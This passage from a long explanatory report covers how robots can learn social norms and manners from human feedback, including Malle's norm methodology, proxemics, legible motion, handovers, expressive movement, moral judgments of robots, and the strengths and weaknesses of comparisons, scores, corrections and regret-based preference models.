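The VLA refused nothing, and it looks like the best behaved of the three in the last column only because it was bad at the tasks. In any test that counts harmful outcomes, a lack of skill can look like good behaviour. A robot can therefore become more dangerous as its skills improve, even if its values don't change.

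RoboHarm is weaker evidence of a gap than the Claude experiment because it has no matching set of written requests. Stabbing a doll also hurts nobody, and a model may have recognised that the target was a doll. A higher refusal rate isn't always better either, since a robot that declines to push hard on anything can't free a jammed door. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) points out that the same forceful action can help or harm depending on the context, and argues that aligning a model with human values may interfere with skills people want.

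A model that understands the scene and chooses well must still carry out the action. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) put language models in control of a simulated G1 on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task, then ten scored ones in new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. Every model could walk to a goal without disturbing a package on the way, but together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. Most of the scoring was based on outcomes, so a dish counted if it came to rest in the rack with the robot's hands clear, even if the robot had handled it roughly.

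Chatbot training gives little help at this stage. Raters judged the model's words, and their judgements contain no information about how fast to bring a cup towards someone's face. The model may also respond too slowly. A pause of several seconds is harmless in a conversation, but if a robot takes that long to react, a person who steps in front of it will have to jump aside.

A developer can find out which ability a model lacks by adding help one piece at a time. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a report on a simulated contest between four general models, describes a robot that had to lift a cooking pot. The model recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly. With a sentence added to the prompt telling it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, so its control of the arms was already good enough. Fixing the problem did not require collecting any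 comparisons.

The same procedure would work for manners. If a robot stops bringing the knife once someone tells it that the person is a toddler, it needs better perception. If it has that information and still brings the knife, it is choosing badly, and clearer rules or further training on choices might help. If it identifies the norm and picks the right action but still bangs the plate down beside a sleeping baby, more text won't make the movement quieter. The developer then needs either a better skill for placing objects or human judgements of the movement itself.

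## Choosing the social norms a robot should learn

Before people can judge a robot's manners, a developer has to choose which ones to ask about. For a robot that serves toast, speed and hygiene are fairly obvious choices. The right choices are harder to guess for a robot that shares a corridor with patients, relatives and people pushing beds. HRI researchers have studied what people expect of robots for decades, and their work can supply many of them. These are largely social norms, which are shared expectations, tied to a setting, about what one should or should not do.

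### From a setting to a list of norms

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure developed at Brown University. Researchers first find out which norms a community holds for a setting. They put those norms into software that plans a robot's actions, and members of the community then correct the plans. The cycle repeats in more realistic conditions until the robot is reliable enough to deploy.

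The procedure depends on a definition of a norm with five parts:

$$N = \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

$S$ is the community, $C$ the context and $A$ the action. $D_f$ measures how strongly people demand or forbid the action, from −1 (most strictly forbidden) through 0 (merely permitted) to +1 (most strictly required). $P$ is the extent to which people comply. An action counts as a norm only if enough people demand it of each other and enough of them do it. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people both do it and expect it of others. Putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, since many people do it but don't demand it of anyone.

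A pairwise comparison shows which trajectory a rater liked better, but not whether the rater would object to the other one. Malle and colleagues make a similar complaint about reinforcement learning in general, saying that a single reward can mix personal tastes with a community's rules.

Researchers showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a boardroom to find out which norms each setting brings to mind. Each person had a minute per picture to type either what one is "supposed to do here" or what one is "not allowed to do here". On average, 77% of people typed the most popular requirement for a setting, but agreement fell quickly further down the list. Many norms were specific to one setting. Of the 80 most popular requirements, ten for each of eight settings, 70 came up in only one setting, as did 37 of the 80 most popular prohibitions. A general list of good manners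 would therefore leave out most of what people expect a robot to do in a particular place.

People also hold norms that they don't think of within a minute. In a second experiment, 100 people looked at a picture and pressed yes or no for each of 14 actions, half from that setting's own list and half from the lists for other settings. More than 90% recognised the setting's own requirements, but they also accepted those from other settings about half the time. Some of these may apply in both places. People can also easily say yes to a rule that sounds reasonable, so yes-or-no questions probably produce too long a list, while typing from memory probably produces one that is too short.

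Researchers can measure the strength of each norm by asking people which ordinary term fits it, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". People largely agree on how to order these terms, so researchers can convert each answer to a number.

### A robot in a hospital corridor

Malle and colleagues' example of a robot is a nurse's assistant, but none of their eight settings was a hospital. Suppose a team applied the procedure to a robot that carries medicines and linen along a ward corridor.

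The team would first have to decide whose norms count. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied a hospital that already had a delivery robot. Staff on the postpartum units worked it into their routine, but staff on the medical units, where the corridors were busier and people had less patience for interruptions, resisted the same robot. The team should therefore recruit people from the ward where the robot will work, including patients and visitors as well as staff.

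These people would look at pictures of the corridor at different moments, such as when it is empty, when someone is pushing a bed along it, or at night. The team would also read the hospital's manuals and interview staff, as Malle and colleagues recommend. Part of the resulting list might look like this, with invented strengths except for the last, which is an example from Malle and colleagues:

| What triggers the norm | What the robot should do | Strength |
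|---|---|---|
| Someone is pushing a bed towards it | Pull over and stop | +0.9 |
| It enters a patient's room with medicine | Announce itself | +0.7 |
| It is night | Keep quiet | +0.6 |
| Two people are talking in its path | Not pass between them | −0.5 |
| It has any task to do | Be efficient | +0.3 |

The robot then looks for the plan that breaks the fewest and weakest norms. It receives a penalty for violating a norm but no reward for obeying one. Otherwise it would accumulate endless reward just by not crashing into things, because at any moment that means obeying countless prohibitions.

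Suppose a hospital robot meets two relatives talking. In the simplest version of the calculation, passing between them carries a penalty of 0.5 and waiting carries a penalty of 0.3 for lost efficiency, so the robot waits. If it is carrying blood for an operation, and the ward holds a norm of strength +0.9 against delaying urgent deliveries, the penalty for waiting rises to 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the robot passes between them. On an ordinary daytime delivery, it could avoid both penalties by saying "excuse me". At night, speaking would carry a penalty of 0.6, so the robot should wait.

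If a robot adds up the strengths of its violations, several small inconveniences could outweigh something serious. Four violations of strength 0.3 total 1.2, which is more than the 0.9 for blocking a hospital bed. A developer would need to set some limits that no total can override. Malle and colleagues also allow for a robot that has to consult a supervisor before trading some norms against others.

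A robot can follow a social norm only if it recognises the situation that calls for it. Malle and colleagues proposed starting with about a dozen broad contexts, such as "hallway" and "patient room", then adding variants such as a room with a doctor present. The variants resolve apparent contradictions between norms. For example, "be quiet in a patient's room" seems to conflict with "announce yourself", but the second applies when the robot is delivering medicine. In 2020 they suggested using an image classifier to recognise contexts. A vision-language model (VLM) could now do this with less preparation, though the models in Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations often misinterpreted their surroundings.

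In the last stage, people from the ward play what Malle and colleagues call a Norm Learning Game. The robot receives a task and proposes a plan in text, and a player corrects mistakes such as misreading the context, missing a norm or giving one the wrong strength. Later rounds move to virtual reality and then to a physical robot. Safe practice is particularly useful for teaching prohibitions, because well-behaved people rarely break them in front of a learner. This is also a problem for imitation learning, because a recording of a nurse walking around two people in conversation doesn't show that walking between them would have been rude.

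Malle and colleagues wrote that the procedure had yet to be fully tested, so it is best read as a plan supported by two small experiments on how people recall norms. It could still improve preference training now. A developer could use the triggers to choose which moments to film, and the norms to write specific questions for the collection stage, such as which robot made way for the bed more considerately.

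### Distance and approach

Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from each other and from robots. The anthropologist Edward Hall described four zones in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). Intimate distance extends to about 45 centimetres, personal distance to 1.2 metres and social distance to about 3.6 metres, with public distance beyond that. Hall based the zones mainly on middle-class Americans from the north-east and did not present them as universal.

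*Influences on Proxemic Behaviors in Human-Robot Interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) measured how close 30 people were comfortable being to a robot, both when they approached it and when it approached them. People with experience of pets or robots accepted smaller distances. When the robot's head pointed at the person's face instead of their feet, women kept further away and men came closer. Thirty people are too few to put much weight on a difference between the sexes, but the experiment gives a good reason to set distance and gaze together. A robot that looks at someone to show it has noticed them may have to stop further away. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) cites work on four-legged robots which found that posture and distance strongly affect how people feel around them.

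A fixed distance would also fail in a corridor. Suppose the corridor is 2.4 metres wide, the robot takes up 0.6 metres and a person 0.5. If they keep to opposite walls, the gap between them is 1.3 metres, just outside Hall's personal zone. A linen trolley half a metre wide parked against one wall cuts the gap to 0.8 metres, and a robot with a strict 1.2-metre rule can't pass anyone there. It would do better to pull in before the trolley and let the person through.

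### Showing where the robot is going

A robot can keep a polite distance and still leave people unsure what it will do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movement from legible movement, two properties that are easily confused. A predictable movement is the one an onlooker would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, and is usually the efficient one. A legible movement lets an onlooker who doesn't know the goal work it out early.

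Their model assumes that the onlooker expects the robot to be roughly efficient. After watching it move from its start $q_0$ to its present position $q$, the onlooker judges each possible goal $G$ by how sensible the path so far would be on the way there:

$$P(G \mid q_0 \to q) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-V_G(q)}}{e^{-V_G(q_0)}}\; P(G)$$

$V_G(q)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from $q$, and $P(G)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. Each 10 centimetres of travel costs one unit. If the hand heads straight for the left cup, halfway there it is 20.6 centimetres from that cup and 25 from the other, and the onlooker gives the left cup a 61% chance. If the hand is instead 10 centimetres further left at that point, it is still 20.6 centimetres from the left cup but 32 from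 the right one, and the chance rises to 76%. The detour makes the whole path only about four centimetres longer, but a reward for efficiency would train the robot not to take it.

Robots can also announce their intentions. Cohen and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared ways to do this in videos of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They showed 210 people ten clips each, about ten seconds long, in which Spot was about to turn, set off, pass someone or deal with a pedestrian crossing. Viewers predicted what it would do next from six options.

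| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Speech | about 82% |
| Text on the robot | about 88% |

Random guessing among six options would be right about 17% of the time, so viewers without a signal were essentially guessing. The high scores for text and speech are unsurprising, since a sign reading "turning left" nearly gives the answer. The video also showed the sign enlarged. On a ward, a patient without glasses might not be able to read it, and speech could wake people at night. The experiment also doesn't test the approach of Dragan and colleagues, because the robot's basic path stayed the same in each scenario.

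For someone designing a reward, the ratings are more informative than the ranking. Body movement tripled the accuracy of viewers' predictions, yet viewers were slightly less confident in them than with no signal (about 4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between signals. Asking raters which robot they trusted more might therefore have missed a large gain in legibility. A better method is to stop the video early, ask what will happen next and use the share of correct answers as the score.

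### Handing things over

A handover can go wrong even when the object reaches the right person. In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs*, Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011) watched people take objects from a robot called HERB. Some people didn't realise that the robot was offering them something, and others tried to take the object before the robot was ready. A clear change from a carrying pose to an offering pose eliminated the early attempts. This is another case of legibility, but here the person has to work out when to act as well as what the robot is doing.

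*Human Preferences for Robot-Human Hand-over Configurations* (2011) compared two ways of choosing the pose a robot uses to hand someone an object. One set of poses came from people's examples, and a computer calculated the other from a model of human reach. People preferred the learned poses on several criteria, but the calculated ones made the object easier to reach. A reward model trained on preferences alone might therefore favour the pose that people like over the one that helps them most. For a patient who can't lean forward in bed, ease of reach should matter more than general preference.

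A robot handing over an object must also decide when to let go. In *Grip Forces and Load Forces in Handovers*, Chan, Parker and colleagues (2012) measured the forces when people passed objects to each other. They concluded that the giver is responsible for not dropping the object and the receiver for an efficient transfer. A robot can copy this norm by holding on until it feels the other person take the weight.

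### Expressive movement

Some movements contribute nothing to a task but change how people feel about the robot. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025), in *ELEGNT*, built a robotic desk lamp at Apple to study them. They described its objective as a sum:

$$F(\tau) + \gamma E(\tau)$$

$F$ scores whether the trajectory $\tau$ reaches the goal, $E$ scores what it expresses along the way, and $\gamma$ sets how much $E$ counts. $F$ and $E$ roughly match an outcome reward and a qualitative reward, although here animators and researchers designed the movements by hand.

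Twenty-one Apple employees watched videos of the lamp doing six tasks in two styles, functional and expressive. The functional lamp ($\gamma = 0$) moved only as the task required, while the expressive lamp ($\gamma > 0$) also did things like look towards a person who was gesturing, or nudge a cup of water towards them as a reminder to drink. The expressive lamp scored an average of 56 out of 100 across six qualities, including engagement and human-likeness, and the functional lamp scored 29. The advantage was clearest in social tasks. In practical tasks, such as lighting a photograph, the difference was not significant for perceived intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact.

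That is a big gap, but the comparison was tilted towards the expressive lamp. When playing music, for example, it danced while the functional lamp didn't move at all. Several of the qualities, such as having a character, are also close to definitions of expressiveness. Older participants liked the expressive lamp less, and one viewer thought the extra movement would become tiresome once the novelty faded. A ward might reasonably set $\gamma$ near zero when a robot delivers linen and higher when it keeps a child company.

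Expressive movement can also help people judge how certain a robot is. A robot that moves smoothly in every action can look more certain than it is. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed movements for a robot arm to show states such as confidence, curiosity and hesitance, using pauses, retreats and changes in where the arm pointed. For every movement they tested on video, viewers chose the intended state more often than any other. A nurse who sees a robot arm hesitate over two similar medicine bottles could step in.

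Charm becomes a problem when a robot behaves badly. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied people talking face to face with the humanoid robot Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the participants were 50 healthy men, and a hidden operator controlled the robot. For half of the men, Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for the other half it said the same things without moving. After two sessions without errors, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and give illogical advice.

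These errors cut Pepper's influence over the men's decisions by more than half. With the expressive robot, brain activity linked to social reasoning rose, and men with higher levels of the hormone oxytocin trusted it less. The researchers interpret this as wariness towards a partner who has broken a social rule. *Multilevel dynamics* concludes that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that errors do damage. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same team, reports that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The link from brain activity through oxytocin to lost influence came from exploratory analyses. Training should therefore correct errors such as interrupting people before it rewards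 expressive behaviour such as nodding.

### Different standards for robots and people

The Brown experiments asked what people should do in a setting. Using the answers for a robot assumes that people expect the same behaviour from robots as from humans, and research since 2015 gives reasons to doubt that assumption.

That year, Malle and other researchers gave Americans a story about a runaway train in a coal mine. The train will kill four miners unless a repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They also seemed to find it more acceptable for the robot to divert the train, but this result has not held up well. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalysed the original answers and found that 74% of people would permit the robot to act and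 65% the human, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Later American replications found no difference.

Komatsu and colleagues ran experiments in Japan and the United States. In the larger one, the only way to save four miners was to open a chute and drop another worker to his death. About 51% of Japanese participants would permit a robot to do this, and 40% would permit a human to. The American figures were closer, at 55% for a robot and 57% for a human. Across both countries, participants gave an average blame score of 24 to a robot that did nothing and 14 to a human who did nothing, but the difference was not significant among the Americans alone. The scores exclude people who refused to treat the robot as something that can be morally judged. They made up 25% of the Americans and 19% of the Japanese who were asked about a robot.

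Scheutz and Malle tested a version in which the agent deliberately uses one person to save the others. Komatsu and colleagues report that the extra blame for a robot's inaction was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, across their studies of more than 3,000 Americans.

People also judge robots and humans differently in other situations. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), people blamed a robot less for harm than they blamed a human or a company. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments on rescue decisions, in which 3,752 participants thought better of a robot for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept either choice from a human lifeguard. In a case much closer to the hospital corridor, the same article reports that people accept a human nurse's decision to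 medicate a patient by force but reject the same decision by a robot, even when the circumstances and results are the same. Yet they allow both the nurse and the robot to disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. The review *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* also includes an earlier study by Komatsu that found no difference between humans and robots, so nobody can yet offer a simple rule for converting human norms into robot norms.

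Most of these experiments used written stories about life and death, so they don't show whether a robot may pass closer to a patient than a porter may. A team can test this easily by asking half its participants what a porter should do in the corridor and the other half what a robot should do. A porter in a hurry can probably squeeze past with an apology, but a robot doing the same might seem pushy, since few people would think its time was worth more than theirs. A robot can, however, wait outside a door for an hour without anyone feeling awkward about leaving it there.

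### What people do, what they approve of and what is right

Busy hospital staff sometimes skip the hand gel. Nearly all of them would agree that they should use it, and they would be right, because clean hands prevent infections. A robot that learned only from recordings of staff would sometimes skip it too, because demonstrations capture what people do.

Pairwise comparisons reflect what people approve of more closely than recordings do. Raters who noticed the missed gel would rate the robot lower, even if they sometimes skip it themselves. In the Brown definition, the comparisons reflect $D_f$ and the recordings reflect $P$. The definition requires both, so a rule that everyone endorses but few people follow might not count as a norm. A robot should usually follow such a rule anyway, which is a good reason to record $D_f$ and $P$ separately.

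Comparisons are also an imperfect measure of approval, because they include matters of taste, such as a dislike of jerky movement, and because raters usually know how the attempt ended. Komatsu and colleagues distinguish judging what someone should do, which people can do in advance, from blaming them afterwards, which also depends on intentions and on whether they could have prevented the outcome. A rater watching a finished trajectory is in much the same position as someone assigning blame, and may forgive a robot that rushes through a narrow gap and happens to miss everyone. Asking people about the rule before they see any video would show how often that happens.

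Neither kind of data can establish what is right. Raters might prefer a robot that makes way for doctors and keeps cleaners waiting, and more comparisons from the same people would only make the reward model's estimate of that preference more certain. The forced-medication result shows that people approve of the act from a nurse and disapprove of it from a robot, but it doesn't show whether they allow the nurse too much or the robot too little. A hospital has to decide that by weighing arguments about patients' rights, the law and professional duties, and then impose its decision as a limit on whatever the robot learns from preferences.

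### Standards for humanoids

Existing safety standards settle few of these questions. Bector and colleagues point out that the requirements for robots working alongside people, now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, cover speed, separation and contact force but not how a robot should communicate its intentions.

The HRI4Humanoids working group wants to develop common terminology and technical specifications for the social behaviour of humanoid robots. Its survey, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, asks experts about seven categories: distance, touch, eye movement, pointing, body movement, sound and timing. Shared terms would make it easier for teams to combine their data, since two sets of raters could mean the same thing by "too close". The categories also help find gaps in a list of norms. The corridor list above, for example, covers distance, sound and timing but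 not where the robot should look or whom it may touch. The survey is aimed at experts in areas such as human-robot interaction and humanoid robots, so a hospital would still have to ask its own patients and visitors.

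## Collecting human judgements of how a task was done

A team can draw its questions about a robot's behaviour from a list of norms. It then has to decide how people will answer them and what people will see or feel before answering.

### Six ways to judge the same attempt

Suppose a robot puts a bowl of soup down too fast and a little spills. Someone watching could say that another attempt was better, give this one 4 out of 10, or tell the robot to slow down near the table. Someone standing beside the robot could take hold of its arm and lower it gently, or press a stop button, while the person waiting for the soup might only flinch.

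| Form | What the developer learns | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which attempt was better, but not why or by how much | Watching two recordings | Judging overall manner with untrained raters |
| Score | Roughly how good one attempt was | Reconciling different people's scales | When no two attempts are similar enough to compare |
| Comment | What was wrong, and sometimes what to do instead | Writing it, then interpreting it | Early on, before the team knows which qualities matter |
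| Physical correction | A better movement from that point on | A person within reach of the robot | Faults that are easier to show than to describe |
| Stopping the robot | That its behaviour had become unacceptable | Constant attention | Safety limits |
| Facial reaction | That something pleased or alarmed someone | Cameras, consent and guesswork | Finding moments worth asking about |

Pairwise choice is the default, partly because researchers assume people find comparing easier than scoring. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparisons also train better policies. They built reward models from six kinds of feedback in ten simulated tasks, which included walking robots, a robot arm and driving in traffic. The six kinds were scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to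 a type of situation, and comparisons between two such descriptions. Each dataset had 10,000 items.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. Descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Adding errors to the feedback degraded the reward models built from scores and comparisons more than those built from descriptions.

All of this feedback was simulated. A program calculated most of it from the true reward, and the demonstrations and corrections came from policies already trained on the task. A program can produce 10,000 corrections as easily as 10,000 comparisons, but corrections take a person more effort. The study is therefore good evidence that comparisons aren't inherently more informative, but it doesn't show which kind of feedback is the best use of a person's time. It also doesn't show that collecting every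 kind is best. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind of feedback on one simulated runner, but did no better than the average kind on a simulated walker.

### Scores and comments from real people

People often score the same behaviour differently when they see it again, but the two scores are usually close. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 online workers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them they were repeats. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad, and half scored it from 0 to 10. The good-or-bad group gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. The 0-to-10 group repeated their exact score for only 25.2% of clips, but came within two points for 77.7%.

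Even with a two-point difference allowed, people answering at random would match their first answer less often with scores than with two buttons. If they used all 11 scores equally often, they would land within two points of their first answer about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for good or bad. Scoring also took hardly any longer, at about nine seconds a clip for both groups.

Workers' standards also drifted between the two viewings. Of the 90 workers, 74 changed their average rating by more than half a point, or by more than five percentage points in the good-or-bad group. Most of them gave higher ratings the second time, although the clips were identical. A developer who used raw scores could mistake this for improvement in the robot.

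Two people can also give the same number for different reasons. In Georgiou, Wang and colleagues' *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, 36 people scored a real robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. A wrong choice could be partly right in two ways, by including some of the winning cards or by satisfying some of the rules. Scores depended only on the winning cards for nine people, only on the rules for seven, and on both for 20. All of these approaches were reasonable, but some trained a simulated learner significantly better than others. Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference to how well a person's approach worked.

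The same thing could easily happen with the soup. One person might give 6 because the bowl arrived, and another because the robot at least slowed down a little. A comment would show the reason for the score, and could also reveal aspects of quality that the developer hadn't thought of. But it is difficult to turn free-form speech into something a robot can learn from. Tarakli (2026) proposes a system for interpreting the varied remarks children make when they teach robots.

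### Corrections, and when people make them

A physical correction marks a bad movement and shows a better one, but its value depends on when the person steps in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half.

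People failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures but only 2.8% of the good robot's. They also intervened needlessly in 9.8% of the attempts that the good robot would have got right, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the good robot too much and let its mistakes through. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard than a clumsy one, which they give the benefit of the doubt.

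If this holds as a single robot improves, a system that treats silence as approval will learn more bad habits early in training than later. Needless corrections do less damage because they still point to the right hole.

The timing of a correction is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) turned 876 corrections by 120 people into pairwise comparisons. At 30 points along the path, the person's movement counted as better than the robot's planned movement. In the period before the person stepped in, each moment counted as worse than the one before it, on the theory that people intervene when errors have built up.

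Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. Those from before it were better for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds instead of 1.2. One correction can provide dozens of comparisons, but they are far from independent because they all come from a single decision. Wang has not yet used the results to train a robot.

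People also intervene late, because they are distracted or hope the robot will recover. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. They measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, with a program acting as supervisor. Policies trained on prompt takeovers earned an average reward of 4,165, compared with 3,343 for policies trained on the same amount of data from late takeovers.

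One remedy is to ask supervisors afterwards to rate how late they took over, on a four-point scale. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the supervisor could no longer prevent a crash. The ratings help to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover counts as worse than one that didn't, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first stretch as during the second.

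Human supervisors tried this on simulated roads. On a motorway, 34% of runs with the resulting policy ended in a crash or another serious driving error, compared with 85% for a policy that only copied the supervisors and 83% for one that also learned from 2,200 ordinary comparisons. The gains over copying were smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and a junction (40% against 45%). A two-dimensional driving simulator is much simpler than a kitchen, but asking "how late were you?" takes little effort, and the question would also make sense for someone who had pressed a robot's stop button.

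Facial reactions take no effort to give, but someone has to interpret them. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) class them as implicit rather than deliberate feedback. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to estimate rewards in a game from viewers' faces, then used it to evaluate a robot arm's movements. In a home, a person who frowns may be reacting to something other than the robot, such as a text message. Reactions are probably most useful for finding the moments in a long recording that someone should be asked about.

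### How people teach

Learning algorithms usually treat a reward as a judgement of what the robot has just done, but people also use rewards to say what they want next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could send positive or negative messages, and could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. Fifteen of them rewarded the empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie. The empty objects showed no progress on the cake, so these participants were evidently telling Sophie what to pick up.

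The instructions had described the messages as feedback, and Sophie's algorithm could only process them that way. The software that trained Nexi would also have handled them incorrectly, because it applied each button press to what the robot had just done.

On average, 69.8% of the messages were positive. Most people praised more than they criticised even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped criticising it because it didn't visibly react. A developer who judges a robot by the balance of praise and criticism will think it is doing well when it is performing badly.

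People also adjust their teaching to what they believe about the learner. Sophie's teachers sent more messages per action as the session went on, apparently because they saw that the messages were working. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. Teachers judged whether a robot was learning from its visible behaviour. Some exaggerated their demonstrations or changed their timing even when the robot was following a script and learning nothing.

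When people can instruct a robot as well as evaluate it, nearly all of them do both. *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023) reports an experiment at Brown University in which people taught norms to a simulated healthcare robot. They could either tell it what to do or evaluate what it proposed, and 89.5% used both methods. Their choice depended on how hard the task was, what the robot had just done and how well it had been learning. Chi and Malle (2023) found in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* that people's growing trust in the robot also affected this choice.

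An interface that accepts only ratings therefore leaves out part of what people want to say. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues built a learner that accepts both instruction and evaluation. The learner had to cross a grid of 50 squares to reach a goal without entering forbidden rooms, while a simulated teacher either named the right move (instruction) or scored the move it had made (evaluation). More instruction tended to reduce norm violations, and more evaluation tended to help the learner reach the goal. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation was the best compromise.

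The proportions made only a modest difference, and the simulated teachers switched at random, whereas people choose when to switch. The results are therefore stronger evidence for offering both options than for any particular ratio. In related work at Brown, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports that a robot learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable than when they judged how it moved through them. On a hospital ward, someone could say "stay out of the treatment room" once instead of marking down every trajectory that enters it.

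### What makes one clip better than another

Someone comparing two clips could judge what happened in them or how well the robot chose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge what happened, so they put the sum of each clip's rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers call that sum the partial return, written $\Sigma_A$ for clip A:

$$P_{\text{return}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Sigma_A - \Sigma_B)}}$$

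Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall regret:

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big]$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

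Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected total reward from situation $s_t$ onwards if the robot acts perfectly. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward if the robot first takes action $a_t$ and acts perfectly afterwards. The two are equal when $a_t$ is a perfect decision, so that decision adds nothing to regret.

Suppose a robot is five steps from a table and loses one point for each step. In clip A it takes two steps towards the table, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the first formula predicts an even split. Clip A's regret is 0. Clip B leaves the robot seven steps away after losing two points, so its best possible total would be −9 instead of −5, a regret of 4. The second formula therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer clip A. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the same regret for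 a similar pair.

The formulas can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape has been penalised so far, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash, while regret favours the car that avoided the crash.

This matters when judging how a robot did a task, because careless behaviour often does no harm. Suppose one robot carries hot soup around a child sitting on the floor, and another takes an equally short route over the child's head. Neither spills any. If a spill would lose 100 points and the second route has a 5% chance of one, that route adds five points of regret, but both routes have the same partial return.

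In a driving game on a grid, the regret model predicted real people's choices better than partial return did, and the policies it produced tended to serve people better. But the game had no chance events, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge a robot that took a risk and avoided harm by luck. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful when they know little about the task.

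A team can avoid some of the problem through its choice of clips. Knox and colleagues show that the two formulas agree when both clips start from the same situation and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. The choice of formula matters most for short clips from the middle of a task.

Another option is to change how raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to follow whichever formula the algorithm assumes. Showing raters the calculated partial return or regret brought their choices close to the intended formula, but a developer who could calculate those numbers wouldn't need raters. Training people to apply a formula also worked well, but in a follow-up, people trained on one task did not apply one of the formulas to a new task at all, possibly because it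 was too tiring. Rewording the question was the easiest change, but it had significant effects only for certain formulas in certain settings.

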